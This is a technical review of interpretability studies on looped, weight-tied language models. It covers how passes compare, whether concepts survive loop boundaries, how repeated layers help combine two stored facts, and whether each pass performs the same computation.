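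After 20,000 training steps, the updates from different passes of eight-pass models were less similar to one another than at initialization, but every pair that excluded the final pass was still positively correlated. The final pass's update was weakly or negatively correlated with the others. In a trained untied model with 48 layers, only nearby layers had similar updates.

The comparison is less even after training than before. The researchers compared whole passes of 12 to 48 layers in the loops but single layers in the untied model. Adding up a block's updates can hide large differences between its layers. The loops also used the 1/N factor, which shrinks each pass's change to the state, so consecutive passes receive more similar inputs. The trained models therefore give some evidence that passes are similar, but it is hard to say how much more similar they are than blocks of the same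 size in an untied model.

### The same map seen from two places

Wang and Reid compared how passes transform the state using the Jacobian lens, whose matrix records average responses. They fitted separate lenses to the ends of different passes and compared those that started the same number of layers before their own targets. If every pass transforms the state in the same way, the lenses' matrices should be alike.

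In Huginn, lenses aimed at the ends of passes 8 and 12 were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. The similarity fell to 0.43 when the researchers shifted one lens by a single pass. In Ouro, lenses at matched offsets on different passes had an average similarity of 0.885, compared with 0.716 for mismatched offsets and 0.555 for random pairs. Within the middle layers of each pass, where Ouro's concepts are easiest to read, the average for matched offsets rose to 0.932.

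The result changed when Wang and Reid aimed all of Ouro's lenses at the final output. Lenses that started from the same physical layer on different passes had a similarity of 0.676, slightly below the 0.711 for all pairs. Similarity fell with distance, from 0.989 for adjacent layers to 0.804 for layers 48 apart and 0.087 for layers 190 apart. It did not rise at multiples of 48, where the same weights run again, so by this measure Ouro looks like any network with 192 layers.

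Both results can hold because the two kinds of lens cover different stretches of computation. Let P be the map from a given layer to the end of its own pass, and A the map for one whole pass. If every pass works in the same way, the four passes of Ouro give:

| Starting pass | Map to the end of that pass | Map to the final output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | A³P |
| 2 | P | A²P |
| 3 | P | AP |
| 4 | P | P |

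The middle column repeats exactly, while the last column depends on how many passes remain. In the earlier example, where A turned the state by 90 degrees, A and A² have a cosine similarity of zero even though both are built from the same pass. A lens aimed at the final output mainly reflects how much computation is left, which hides the repetition.

This explanation treats each pass as a fixed matrix, but a real pass is nonlinear, so the way it transforms a state depends on that state. Two passes with the same weights will act almost identically if they receive almost the same state. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each layer's state was from its value after 128 passes. Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama soon settled close to that value, while the smaller Ouro-1.4B kept drifting.

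Much of Huginn's 0.9991 similarity may therefore come from a loop that has already settled by pass 8. That makes the figure weaker evidence of whether pass 1 transforms the state as pass 12 does. Ouro shows a similar trend on a smaller scale. Its similarity reaches 0.988 between passes 3 and 4, by which time its prediction has mostly settled too.

The 0.885 also has no untied baseline. Two layers of an untied model that are both 20 layers from their targets may have more similar maps than two layers at different distances, even though they share no weights. Making this comparison in Qwen would show how much of the similarity comes from tying. Because a lens is an average over prompts, similar lenses can also hide different computations on a single prompt. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) reports that the algorithm can differ from pass to pass in a small looped model trained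 to follow paths through graphs.

Even after a loop has fully converged, the state can have different formats at different layers of the block. Blayney and colleagues found that each layer tends towards its own fixed point. The state changes as it moves through the block, then returns to the same value at the start of the next pass. Layer 3 therefore receives the same state on every pass, but that state can be quite different from the one layer 4 receives.

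### Carrying Italy across a loop boundary

The riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot directly tests whether a concept's vector survives from one pass to the next. Wang and Reid first confirmed that Ouro's states encoded Italy in the middle of both pass two and pass three. They then used a lens to carry the pass-two state forward to the middle of pass three and checked whether Italy could still be recovered from the result.

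The lens did not preserve Italy across Ouro's pass boundary. The carried state's component along Italy was only about a tenth of that in the real pass-three state, and no more distinct than the component for an unrelated word. Distance alone does not explain this, because the lens crossed between 32 and 60 layers in Ouro, and the Qwen lens had carried Italy across 39. The Qwen lens did so even though it was worse at reproducing the state as a whole, with a cosine of 0.19 to the real one, compared with 0.31 to 0.45 across Ouro's boundary. Italy was also preserved within a single pass of Ouro.

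Wang and Reid attribute the failure to the boundary between passes. Training supervised the output of every pass, so each pass has to end in a state that the output head can turn into a word. The next pass converts that state back into the form its middle layers use. On this account, passes exchange results in the format of the output words, and each pass rebuilds concepts such as Italy.

The states around the boundary fit this account, in that the state becomes readable where training required it to be. At the end of pass three, the head's top word matches the final output for 92% of tokens. One layer before the end of pass four, it matches for only 71%, even though the model has run 47 more layers.

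Blayney and colleagues found that in later passes through Ouro-1.4B, the early layers move the state out of the output format that the previous pass had put it in. They used the logit lens to answer school science questions from the state at every layer. In later passes, accuracy fell over the early layers and recovered towards the end. The researchers link this pattern to Ouro's lack of separate layers after the loop to prepare the output.

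A lens can only show that no single linear map carries the representation of Italy from one pass to the next. If the way it was carried varied from prompt to prompt, averaging would cancel it out. Ouro is a carry loop, which passes its state forward without receiving the prompt again, so whatever information pass three needed to recover Italy must have been in that state in some form.

Wang and Reid looked for other signs of the conversion by testing whether a long lens could be split in two at the boundary. For a single prompt, the effect of an early state on a late one is exactly the product of two legs, one from the early state to the cut and one from the cut to the late state. The average effect equals the product of the two legs' averages only if the legs vary independently between prompts. Suppose each leg multiplies a small change by 1 on half the prompts and by 3 on the other half.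 Each leg then averages 2, and the product of the averages is 4. The average of the products is also 4 if the legs vary independently, but it is 5 if both legs are 1 on the same prompts and 3 on the rest.

The researchers split the distance in two and measured the cosine similarity between the average over the whole distance and the product of the averages over the two parts. The similarity was 0.94 to 1.00 for Ouro, cut at a loop boundary; 0.69 to 0.95 for Qwen, cut at layer 24; and 0.25 to 0.84 for Huginn, cut at the end of a pass. They interpret Ouro's high similarity as evidence that each pass gives the next a self-contained summary.

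In an untied model too, the states at any layer determine everything that follows, so Ouro's boundary state is no more complete than Qwen's. The test measures only whether the model's response before the cut varies with its response after it. Converting the state to a standard word format would weaken that link, because the next pass would respond to the word and not to how the previous pass had reached it. Huginn's low score may instead come from the encoded prompt. Every pass receives the same one, so the two legs could vary together even if the state carried little information between them.

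The model could rebuild its representation of Italy on each pass and still use the same direction for it every time. A word's lens direction comes from the lens matrix, and in Ouro's middle layers the matrices for different passes are very similar. Many words therefore probably have similar directions at the same layer of each pass, although similar matrices don't guarantee this for any particular word.

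In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested whether passes share a format by training a linear probe on the states at one layer and pass of an Ouro-2.6B model, then applying it unchanged to the same layer on other passes. The probe had to pick the best of several finished answers, and guessing would have been right 28% of the time. On pass four, probes trained on pass two or three scored within two percentage points of probes trained on pass four itself.

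Kirin concludes that pass one probably holds the information along much the same direction as pass four, but so weakly that a probe trained on pass one estimates the direction poorly. This weakness, rather than a different format, would explain why probes trained on pass one did 11 to 21 points worse on pass four than probes trained there, while probes trained on pass four mostly worked on pass one. Compared with probes trained on pass one, those from pass four did about 5 points worse on pass one at layer 8, 2 points worse at layer 16 and 1 point better at layer 24.

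The evidence for passes two to four is good, but pass one had little signal to test. Even probes trained on pass one were right only 40 to 43% of the time, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 33 and 42% for reasons Kirin could not identify. Answer quality is also a broader property than a concept like Italy. The result does not show that tying is responsible, because probes might transfer just as well between the middle layers of an untied model, which also keep some of their format.

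### Reading words at the loop boundary

Tying and supervision are easier to separate when testing the claim that one decoder works at every boundary. Wang and Reid applied each model's output head directly to its intermediate states on eight prompts. They recorded the probability this gave to the token the model actually produced next, and how often that token ranked first.

| State | Average probability of the next token | Next token came top |
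|---|---|---|
| Ouro, end of a pass | 0.61–0.65 | 64–71% |
| Ouro, middle of a pass | not reported | 1–7% |
| Huginn, inside the loop from pass 3 | 0.02–0.045 | 15–25% |
| Huginn, after the layers that follow the loop | 0.47 | 63% |
| Qwen, middle layers | 0.003 (layer 36) | at most 9% (layers 8–40) |

Huginn and Ouro both have tied weights, but the probabilities at Ouro's boundaries are about 20 times those inside Huginn's loop. Tying is therefore not enough to produce Ouro's result, and the obvious explanation is supervision at every boundary. Huginn is still more readable than Qwen's middle layers. Wang and Reid suggest that Huginn's training had a weaker version of the same effect, because the number of passes varied at random and the error signal therefore reached the loop's output at many different depths.

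In Huginn, two more layers sit between the loop and the output head, and they can convert the state before it reaches the head. With those layers included, the model can answer after different numbers of passes, and its ARC-Easy score after eight passes was close to its score after 32. The layers and head together may therefore be one decoder that works after most passes, even though the head alone decodes the state poorly.

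*Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) provides a better test of tying. Lee, Biloki and colleagues trained looped and untied models on the same kind of data, each with 16 layer applications. The looped models ran eight layers twice, without supervision at the end of the first pass. The researchers then applied the output head at every layer and measured how far its predictions were from the final ones on a scale from 0 to 1, counting a token as converged if the distance was below 0.5.

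Many more tokens had converged halfway through the looped models than halfway through the untied ones. The clearest figures come from models with mixture-of-experts layers, which have several small MLPs and use only some of them for each token. In the looped version, about 65% of tokens had converged by the end of the first pass, compared with about 30% by layer 8 of the untied version. Tokens also converged earlier in looped models with ordinary MLPs than in their untied equivalents, with a sharp jump at the boundary between passes.

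Lee and colleagues attribute this to the layers' position in the block. The last layers produce the model's output on the final pass, so they also leave the state close to the output format at the end of the first pass. Weight tying can therefore make one decoder work at the end of more than one pass without extra supervision. The evidence comes only from small models with two passes and concerns predicted words, not intermediate concepts such as Italy.

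This also complicates Wang and Reid's explanation of Ouro's boundary. They attribute the conversion into words and back to supervision, partly because Huginn has no such supervision and its concepts stay readable from pass to pass. But Ouro loops its whole stack, as the models of Lee and colleagues do, so its last layers have to produce both the final output and the input to the next pass. Tied weights alone would push the state at every boundary some way towards the output format, and the early layers would then have to convert it back. Huginn doesn't have this constraint because separate layers after the loop prepare the output. It also receives the prompt again on each pass, which could keep its concepts readable whatever happened at the boundary.

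Wang and Reid acknowledge that they had only one pretrained checkpoint of each design, so they could not separate the effects of architecture, training and size. They repeated their work on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a version with further training on reasoning, and got very similar results. At the loop boundaries, for example, the average cosine in the splitting test was 0.962, compared with 0.971 for the original. But the second model started from the first one's weights, so the result shows that the boundary survives further training but doesn't show what created it. Finding the cause would require training otherwise identical looped models with and without supervision at each boundary, and with and without separate output layers.

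## What the model gains when the same weights read the state again

A transformer's weights store facts as well as ways of reading the state, and the model can look up a fact only in the layers that store it. Looping runs those layers again, which gives the model more chances to look up the fact. Researchers have studied the effect mainly with two-hop questions, which require a model to combine two facts.

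Suppose a model has learned from separate sentences that Alice's son is Bob and that Bob's wife is Carol. To complete "Alice's son's wife is" without writing out any reasoning, it first has to identify Bob. Researchers call Bob the bridge entity because he links the two facts.

### A fact in a layer that has already run

In an untied model with eight layers, layer 3 might hold the fact about Alice's son and layer 2 the fact about Bob's wife. Layer 2 can retrieve his wife's name if the prompt names Bob, but the two-hop question doesn't. Layer 3 writes Bob into the state at the token "son", and attention in layer 4 can copy that information to the token "wife", but by then layer 2 has already run. Unless a later layer also holds the second fact, the model can't retrieve the answer, Carol. Real models spread a fact over several layers, but they have the same problem.

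In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this problem depth-local storage. Access to the residual stream doesn't solve it. Later layers can read whatever layer 2 wrote, but layer 2 never wrote "Carol" because Bob was not yet in the state when it ran.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found signs of this problem in six Llama and Pythia models. One of their prompts was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where John Lennon is the bridge and Yoko Ono the answer. They identified the entity a state represented by inserting that state into a different prompt and letting the model describe it. When the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the answer around layer 17.

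They then collected questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately. For each question, they saved the state at some layer and ran the prompt again, inserting that state at an earlier layer. This method, called back-patching, amounts to a loop made by hand. It produced the right answer for 32 to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

Those figures count a question as rescued if any pair of layers worked, and a 40-layer model has 780 pairs. Biran and colleagues therefore present back-patching as a way to analyse models rather than a practical method. Back-patching also gives the model more layers of computation, so some of the failures may have come from too little depth rather than from where a fact was stored.

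Training a small model on invented facts makes it easier to separate these explanations. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 facts about each of 2,000 entities. The training data included every fact on its own, along with many two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts. They tested the model on new pairings of those facts, which they call in-distribution questions, and on pairings of the other 5%, which they call out-of-distribution. We call that 5% isolated facts, because training never combined them with other facts.

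The model fitted its training data within about 14,000 steps, but until then it answered at most 9% of the new in-distribution questions. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them. Such a late jump from memorizing to generalizing is called grokking. Accuracy on isolated facts did not change even after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues traced the computation and found that the lower layers computed the bridge and the upper layers looked up the second fact. The bridge was also present halfway up the model for questions that used isolated facts. But the upper layers had learned their own copies only of facts that came second in training questions, which never included isolated facts.

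A second task, comparing two entities' ages, supports this explanation. Here the model did generalize to isolated facts. It could look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. An untied model can evidently combine facts it has only seen separately, as long as neither lookup depends on the other's result.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated the cases further. Their eight-layer model eventually succeeded when only the first fact was isolated, but always failed when the second was. They explain that training on single facts doesn't help the upper layers because the lower layers have already found the answer, so the upper layers learn only to convert it into an output word. The researchers then trained just the upper layers on the isolated facts, supplying each fact's entity and relation as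 internal states instead of words. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially, although this extra training included no two-hop questions.

### How a second pass reaches the fact

A loop of four layers that runs twice also has an unrolled depth of eight. In this example, layers 2 and 3 hold the same facts as before.

1. On pass one, layer 3 writes Bob into the state at "son".
2. On pass two, attention in layer 1 copies Bob from "son" to "wife".
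3. Layer 2 runs again, this time with both Bob and the relation "wife" in the state, and writes Carol.
4. Layers 3 and 4 carry Carol to the output.

A looped model needs only one copy of the second fact, while an untied stack would need a copy at each depth where the fact might be needed.

Looping does not let a given set of weights store more facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), the paper that introduced Ouro, found that models with 1 to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) got matching results with one, four and eight passes.

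If that ratio held at a larger scale, the 2.4 billion weights in Ouro-2.6B's layers could store about 4.8 billion bits, and an untied stack of the same depth could store four times as much. The untied stack would have room for extra copies of facts, but training would do little to produce them for facts that appear only on their own. In the Ouro paper, looped models also did better than untied models with the same number of parameters on a task that required manipulating stored knowledge. Both kinds of model store about the same number of facts, so the looped models' advantage is in using them.

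Wang and colleagues tested weight sharing by giving layers 5 to 8 the same weights as layers 1 to 4. The model then began to answer questions about isolated facts, though it learned these much more slowly than in-distribution questions.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in more detail with the same kind of data and a four-layer block. With a single pass, the model never learned to combine isolated facts. Learning to do so took about 7,000 epochs (runs through the training data) with two passes and about 2,000 with four. The models first memorized the training questions, then generalized to new pairings of familiar facts, and later to combinations of isolated facts.

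An untied eight-layer model did as much computation as the two-pass loop and had twice as many layers of weights, but it never answered a question about isolated facts. Extra depth therefore does not explain the loop's success on this task.

The two groups describe the untied model's failure slightly differently. Kohli and colleagues found that, for isolated facts, the bridge became readable only from about layer 7, whereas Wang and colleagues found it already readable at layer 5. In both accounts, the remaining layers can't supply the second fact.

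High accuracy after long training does not guarantee that a looped model solves a question by these steps. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examined a transformer with shared parameters and found that grokking and a general mechanism for combining facts can each occur without the other.

### Longer chains and too many passes

A loop can also run for more passes than it did in training, which might let it follow longer chains of facts. Kohli and colleagues tested this with 200 entities and 10 relations, training on longer chains only after a model had reached 95% accuracy on shorter ones. Models trained with six passes learned chains of up to 13 facts, and could follow chains of up to 17 when given more passes at test time. For models trained with eight passes, the limit rose from 16 facts to 24.

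Part of that difference arose because the eight-pass model had trained on longer chains. When both models trained only on chains of up to 12 facts, extra passes let the six-pass model handle chains of up to 14 facts and the eight-pass model chains of up to 19. Models trained with four passes or fewer gained nothing from extra passes. Untied models with up to 24 layers learned shorter chains than looped models of the same unrolled depth, and did not handle chains longer than those they had learned.

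An earlier version of the experiment seemed to show much more because its dataset allowed a shortcut. Models trained on chains of 40 facts appeared to follow chains of 80. Kohli and colleagues replaced individual states to see which ones affected the answer, and found that only the last few relations mattered. Many starting points led to the same entity, so the model could guess the end of the chain without following it. The researchers removed the shortcut by rebuilding the data so that no relation sent two entities to the same one.

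Massoli and colleagues retested the released six-pass model together with three new ones trained the same way. With six passes, the four models could follow chains of up to 13 facts at an average accuracy of at least 80%. A seventh pass raised the limit to 15 facts, and three more passes added nothing. Models trained with a varying number of passes, between two and eight, did better, reaching 25 facts with ten passes after training on chains of up to 19 or 22. A loop can therefore go beyond its training, but usually only by a limited amount.

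Up to its sixth pass, the six-pass model could follow two or three more facts with each extra pass, so its four-layer block must either look up facts at more than one layer or combine some relations in parallel within a pass. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) provides some evidence that a loop can apply the same rule throughout a chain. In a looped model with three layers, the researchers took the state for an entity from early in a chain and inserted it at a position later than any the model had seen in training. The model could still apply the relation at that position to the inserted entity.

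Too many passes can make the model's answers worse. Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between the correct entity's score and its strongest competitor's. The gap grew for the first several passes, peaked and then shrank, an effect known as overthinking. The peak was lower for longer chains, so extra passes overturned those answers more easily. A plausible reason is that a model trained with a fixed number of passes never has to keep a finished answer stable while the same layers continue to run.

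Training with a varying number of passes slowed this decline, but supplying the prompt again on each pass did not prevent it. Kohli and colleagues also stopped the loop once its output was both stable and high-confidence. Checking only for stability often ended the loop too early, because the output could stay equally uncertain from one pass to the next.

The benefits also depended on the model's initial weights. In their main experiments, Kohli and colleagues set some of these weights to zero so that each pass at first left the state unchanged. With ordinary random weights, one of five runs of the same five-pass model gained nothing from extra passes, one improved and stayed stable, and three improved to some extent before getting worse.

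### When the state says Bob but the next pass cannot use him

The four steps above assume that layer 2 can retrieve Carol from the representation of Bob that layer 3 wrote. When a prompt names Bob, layer 2 receives a state built from Bob's embedding, the model's input vector for his name. On pass two, it receives a state that the model produced, which may be quite different.

Fu and colleagues tested this with a particularly hard set of isolated facts. They created two groups of 500 entities each, with ten facts about each entity. The groups shared the same relations, but no fact linked them. The model learned all 10,000 facts separately, but its 10,000 two-hop training questions came only from the first group. Every question about the second group was therefore out of distribution, and none of that group's entities had served as a bridge in training.

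| Model | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Untied, same unrolled depth | below 20% | about 0% |
| Plain loop, two passes | 71.1% | 8.3% |
| Plain loop, bridge embedding mixed in after training | close to 100% | close to 100% |
| DiscoLoop | close to 100% | close to 100% |

The plain loop had learned to work in two steps. After one pass, it could recall each individual fact but answered only 8.8% of its two-hop training questions. It answered all of them after the second pass. When the researchers applied the output head to the state between passes, it gave the correct bridge a probability of 1.000 in both groups, even though the cosine similarity between that state and the bridge's embedding was only 0.33 in the first group and 0.27 in the second.

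A small example shows how both measurements can be true. Let b be a vector of length 1 in the direction of Bob's embedding, and let u be a vector of length 1 at right angles to every word's embedding. Suppose the state is

h = 3b + 9.5u.

The state's cosine with Bob's embedding is 3/√(3² + 9.5²), or 0.30. If the embeddings all have length 10 and are at right angles to one another, the output head gives Bob a score of 30 and every other word zero, so Bob's probability is almost exactly 1. The scores don't depend on u, but the first layers of the next pass have different weights and may respond to it. Those layers also rescale the state before reading it, which leaves the part for Bob less than a third as large as it would be if the input were his embedding.

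Fu and colleagues changed the state between passes at the token where the bridge should appear, without retraining the model. They replaced h with

(1 − α)h + α Norm(w),

where w is the embedding of the word that the output head ranked first. With α at 0.1, accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about 0.5, it approached 100% in both groups. In the example above, if the added vector is as long as the state, mixing the two equally raises the cosine from 0.30 to 0.81.

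The method used only the word the model had already decoded, so it gave the model no information about the answer. The second pass already had the weights to retrieve the second fact and lacked only a suitable input. A lens can therefore decode a concept with complete confidence even when the next pass can't use it reliably. Supervising the first pass, as Ouro's developers did, would not necessarily solve this, since the head could already decode the bridge perfectly.

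DiscoLoop builds the correction into the model. The state that enters the next pass is

h + α Norm(Σ_v p_v W_v),

where W_v is the embedding of word v and p_v is the probability that the output head gives it. If the head is certain, the sum is that word's embedding. If several words are plausible, it is a weighted mixture of their embeddings. The original state remains alongside it, so the loop can still carry information that no single word expresses. The strength α can be fixed or learned for each token.

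DiscoLoop's advantage was larger when questions required three facts. It correctly answered about 65% of the questions about the second group, while the plain loop answered almost none. When Fu and colleagues wrote the two-hop questions as English sentences, DiscoLoop correctly answered about 95% of those about the second group.

The gain was much smaller in ordinary language modelling. The researchers trained one 440-million-parameter model of each of three designs on 20 billion tokens. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven benchmarks and the plain loop 49.3%. The third design, which passed on only the word embeddings and dropped the original state, scored 49.8%. Differences of about a point are weak evidence when there is only one model of each design. Much of ordinary text prediction may also not depend on carrying one clean entity from one pass to the next.

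Kohli and colleagues' looped models learned to combine isolated facts without this correction, so the plain loop's 8.3% is not a general limit on looped models. In their data, an entity in an isolated fact had, on average, about 19 other facts that training did combine, so it would almost always have served as a bridge elsewhere. Training could therefore teach the block to accept that entity in its intermediate form.

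Their data also contained about 7 two-hop questions for every fact that training combined, compared with 2 in Fu and colleagues' data. Wang and colleagues had found that a lower ratio slows generalization. Fu and colleagues stopped training after 3,000 epochs, so their plain loop might have continued to improve.

Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that training alone can produce the alignment. When they ran a four-layer block twice, the cosine similarity between the bridge state after the first pass and the bridge's embedding was 0.68, compared with 0.35 at the same depth in an untied model. The looped model correctly answered 97% of questions in which only the second fact was isolated and 84% of those in which both were. In a version of the task with real facts in natural language, the scores were 79% and 66%.

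### When stored facts become readable

Answering a two-hop question also depends on how early the model retrieves the first fact, because the second lookup can't begin until the bridge entity is in the state. Massoli and colleagues measured this by training models on invented biographies of 20,000 to 100,000 people. They compared looped models that ran an 11-layer block four or eight times with untied models of 44 and 88 layers.

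They trained a tuned lens at each depth to predict facts such as a person's university from the state. If a fact has K equally likely values, its readable bits are

M = log₂ K − cross-entropy,

where the cross-entropy is the lens's average prediction error in bits. M is zero if the lens does no better than guessing evenly among the values, and log₂ K if it is always certain and correct. For a birthplace chosen from 200 cities, the maximum is 7.64 bits. The lens also worked for people whose biographies the model had learned but the lens had not seen. For people missing from the model's training too, it did worse than guessing, so it was reading stored facts and not general patterns in the names.

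The looped models reached half of their final readable bits at 23 to 65% of their unrolled depth. Untied models of the same width needed 81 to 88%, and narrower untied models with about as many parameters as the looped models needed 93 to 99%. Nearly all the models ended with almost the same number of readable bits. If an untied model retrieves Bob four-fifths of the way through its layers, it has few layers left to find his wife.

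The timing of retrieval in looped models varies, however, with how much they have to store and how many passes they are trained with. Models that had to store information about more people reached the halfway point later. Models trained with eight passes needed nearly twice as many passes as those trained with four to reach 95% of their final score, even though each pass had the same number of layers. The models seem to have spread the same retrieval over however many passes were available.

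Massoli and colleagues then trained eight looped models with supervision after every pass, and gave each pass its own final rescaling before the output head. Almost all the readable bits were now available after the first pass, and the final amount was essentially unchanged. So the first pass could already retrieve the facts, but training with supervision only at the end did not reward early retrieval. The same may be true of the untied models, which were supervised only at their last layer. To find out how much of the difference comes from tying, researchers would need to compare looped models supervised after every pass with untied models supervised at the corresponding depths.

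### Replacing the bridge and moving the query

A readable bridge matters only if later passes use it. Massoli and colleagues tested this on chains of ten facts in the six-pass model that Kohli and colleagues had released. They ran two chains that began with different entities but ended with the same relations. At the token where an intermediate entity was readable, they changed the first chain's state h to

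h + P(h_donor − h),

where h_donor is the matching state from the other chain. P keeps only the directions that a probe uses to tell entities apart, 199 of the state's 768 dimensions.

If later passes use the entity, replacing it should make the model follow the rest of the chain from the new entity and give a different final answer. The model did so in 79 to 97% of cases when the researchers made the replacement at passes two to five. Random changes of the same size and number of dimensions had this effect in 10 to 21% of cases. When the replacement state came from a chain that reached the same entity by another route, the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases.

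The new entity took effect gradually. After changes at passes two to four, one more pass made the next two entities in the altered chain readable in 81 to 98% of cases. The new final answer rarely appeared before pass five, so the change had not inserted it directly. In this model, later passes did use the bridge. This evidence comes from one small model trained only on such chains, so it doesn't show how often large language models work this way.

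*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) tested two-hop questions on Ouro itself. Each prompt stated all the facts, so the model didn't have to find them in its weights. For example, a prompt stated that Bob has box D and that box D contains blue, then asked for the color in Bob's box. From pass one to pass three, accuracy rose from 58% to 94% in Ouro-1.4B and from 65% to 99.5% in Ouro-2.6B. Accuracy on questions that needed only one of the facts was already close to 100% after the first pass.

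One explanation is that an attention head may compute its query at the end of the prompt on the first pass, before the state there identifies the box. On a later pass, the same head can compute a better query from the updated state.

To test this, Mu and Wang copied the queries at the last token from pass three into the same layers and heads in pass one, leaving all earlier tokens unchanged. This corrected 90% of the questions that Ouro-1.4B had got wrong on pass one and right on pass three, and 97% for Ouro-2.6B. Queries from a different question corrected only 24% and 21%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four colors. Because the passes share weights, Mu and Wang could match the queries directly, whereas Biran and colleagues had to search for a suitable pair of layers for each question.

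The later queries mostly carried information about where to look. In another test, Mu and Wang used queries from another prompt, in which Bob had a different box. The models most often answered with the color that box had in the current prompt (45% of cases for Ouro-1.4B and 48% for Ouro-2.6B). They gave the other prompt's answer in only 13% and 8% of cases, respectively. Ouro-2.6B often followed the position of a line in the prompt instead, so its queries did not encode only the name of a box.

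The effect was weaker on natural two-hop questions than on these simple prompts, as the later queries corrected fewer of Ouro-2.6B's errors and did not help Ouro-1.4B. Mu and Wang also tried moving queries from deeper to shallower layers in two untied models, which helped by less than 2 percentage points in one and at most 9 in the other. But they moved those queries by no more than 16 layers, compared with 48 in Ouro-1.4B, so the comparison does not show how much of Ouro's improvement comes from sharing weights.

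## Whether every pass performs the same computation

Mu and Wang found that Ouro's attention heads compute better queries on the third pass than on the first. The heads repeat the same computation in the sense that they multiply the state by the same weight matrices on both passes, but they end up attending to different parts of the prompt.

If every pass performs the same kind of step, researchers can apply what they learn from one pass to the others, and adding passes only adds more of those steps. Otherwise, they have to examine each pass separately, much as they examine the layers of an untied model.

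### How fixed weights can act differently

An attention head scores how relevant token j is to token i with

s_ij = (W_Q h_i) · (W_K h_j) / √d,

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices and d is the length of the query. In a loop the matrices stay the same, but the states h_i and h_j change from pass to pass.

Suppose two earlier tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ignoring the scaling by √d, a query of (4, 0) gives them scores of 4 and 0, so the head puts 98% of its attention on the first token. If that pass changes the state so that the next query is (0, 4), the same head puts 98% of its attention on the second token. Different states also activate different MLP neurons, because many neurons output almost nothing unless their input is positive.

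Tied weights therefore don't force a loop to repeat one operation. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a single layer run L times can reproduce any L-layer transformer, even one whose layers all differ. If R of those layers are distinct, the looped layer needs R times as many attention heads, about R times as many neurons and R + 2 extra numbers in the state. In effect, it stores the distinct layers side by side and applies one of them on each pass. This saves few parameters, if any, so tying weights helps mainly when the passes have work in common.

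### Graph walks that advance at different speeds

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang trained small looped models to follow a path through a graph. Each prompt listed every node's successor and gave a starting node, and the model had to name the node eight steps ahead. One model ran a two-layer block eight times and another ran it six times. Both were supervised only on the final answer. The researchers applied the output head after each pass to see which node the model had reached.

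The eight-pass model mostly advanced one node per pass on some walks and two on others. The six-pass model, which had to fit eight steps into six passes, advanced irregularly. Both models stayed at the answer when the researchers ran further passes, so the same block that had moved along the graph on earlier passes kept the same node on later ones.

The number of passes used in training strongly affects how far a looped model gets in each pass. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained looped models to output the running product of a sequence of permutations, so each position depended on all the earlier ones. Correct answers spread along the sequence at a steady rate, which matched the rate needed to finish within the passes allowed in training. Models trained with one pass per position solved 1.00 positions per pass, and those trained with half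 or a quarter as many passes solved 2.00 and 4.00. Each pass in these models did about the same amount of work. The six-pass graph model would need to average 1.33 steps per pass, which may be why its progress was uneven.

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) found a similar adjustment on another graph task. On eight-step walks, a model with 16 passes took about one step per pass in two of three training runs and finished by pass 12. A model with four passes took several steps within a pass.

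### Steering a block without changing its weights

Uneven progress could have many causes, so Wu and colleagues tested directly whether the state controls what the block does next. They froze the six-pass model's weights and inserted a learned linear map J before one additional pass:

h_7 = F(J(h_6)).

The state h_6 held the answer to the original question. The researchers trained one version of J to make the extra pass move one node further, and another to make it move two.

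On graphs that neither the model nor J was trained on, the extra pass reached the next node 48.2% of the time without J and 99.6% of the time with it. The two-step version reached its target 98.2% of the time. J changes each token's state separately, so it can't look up a successor listed elsewhere in the prompt. The frozen block must have done the lookup, and J only changed the block's starting state.

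Applying the one-step map J before each extra pass gave the right node 93.6% of the time with two extra passes, but 56.3% with three. Accuracy probably fell because J and the block together produce states that drift away from those J was trained on.

J could also have made the block perform a new operation. To check, the researchers trained five pairs of models, supervising one model in each pair only on the final answer and the other on every intermediate node. They then fitted new maps to both.

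| Supervision | Without J, an extra pass | One step with J | Two steps with J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | stays at the answer | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Every intermediate node | moves one node | 100% | 13.2% |

The same kind of map succeeded at different things depending on how the model was trained, so J seems to select among operations that the block has already learned. Supervising every step also made the passes more uniform. Ouro showed the same effect when it was trained to cancel pairs of antonyms from a list. It cancelled one pair per pass when every pass was supervised, but with supervision only at the end, it had 255 of 256 answers right by the third of its four passes.

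### What the attention patterns control

An attention head outputs αV, where α is its attention pattern and V holds the values it can retrieve. Wu and colleagues separated the two by copying only α from one run to another. Suppose the model is at node C in run 1, and C's successor is D. In run 2, the model is at node A, whose successor is B, and C's successor in this graph is E. If α determines which record the head reads, copying it from run 1 to run 2 should change run 2's answer from B to E. Copying αV should instead change the answer to D.

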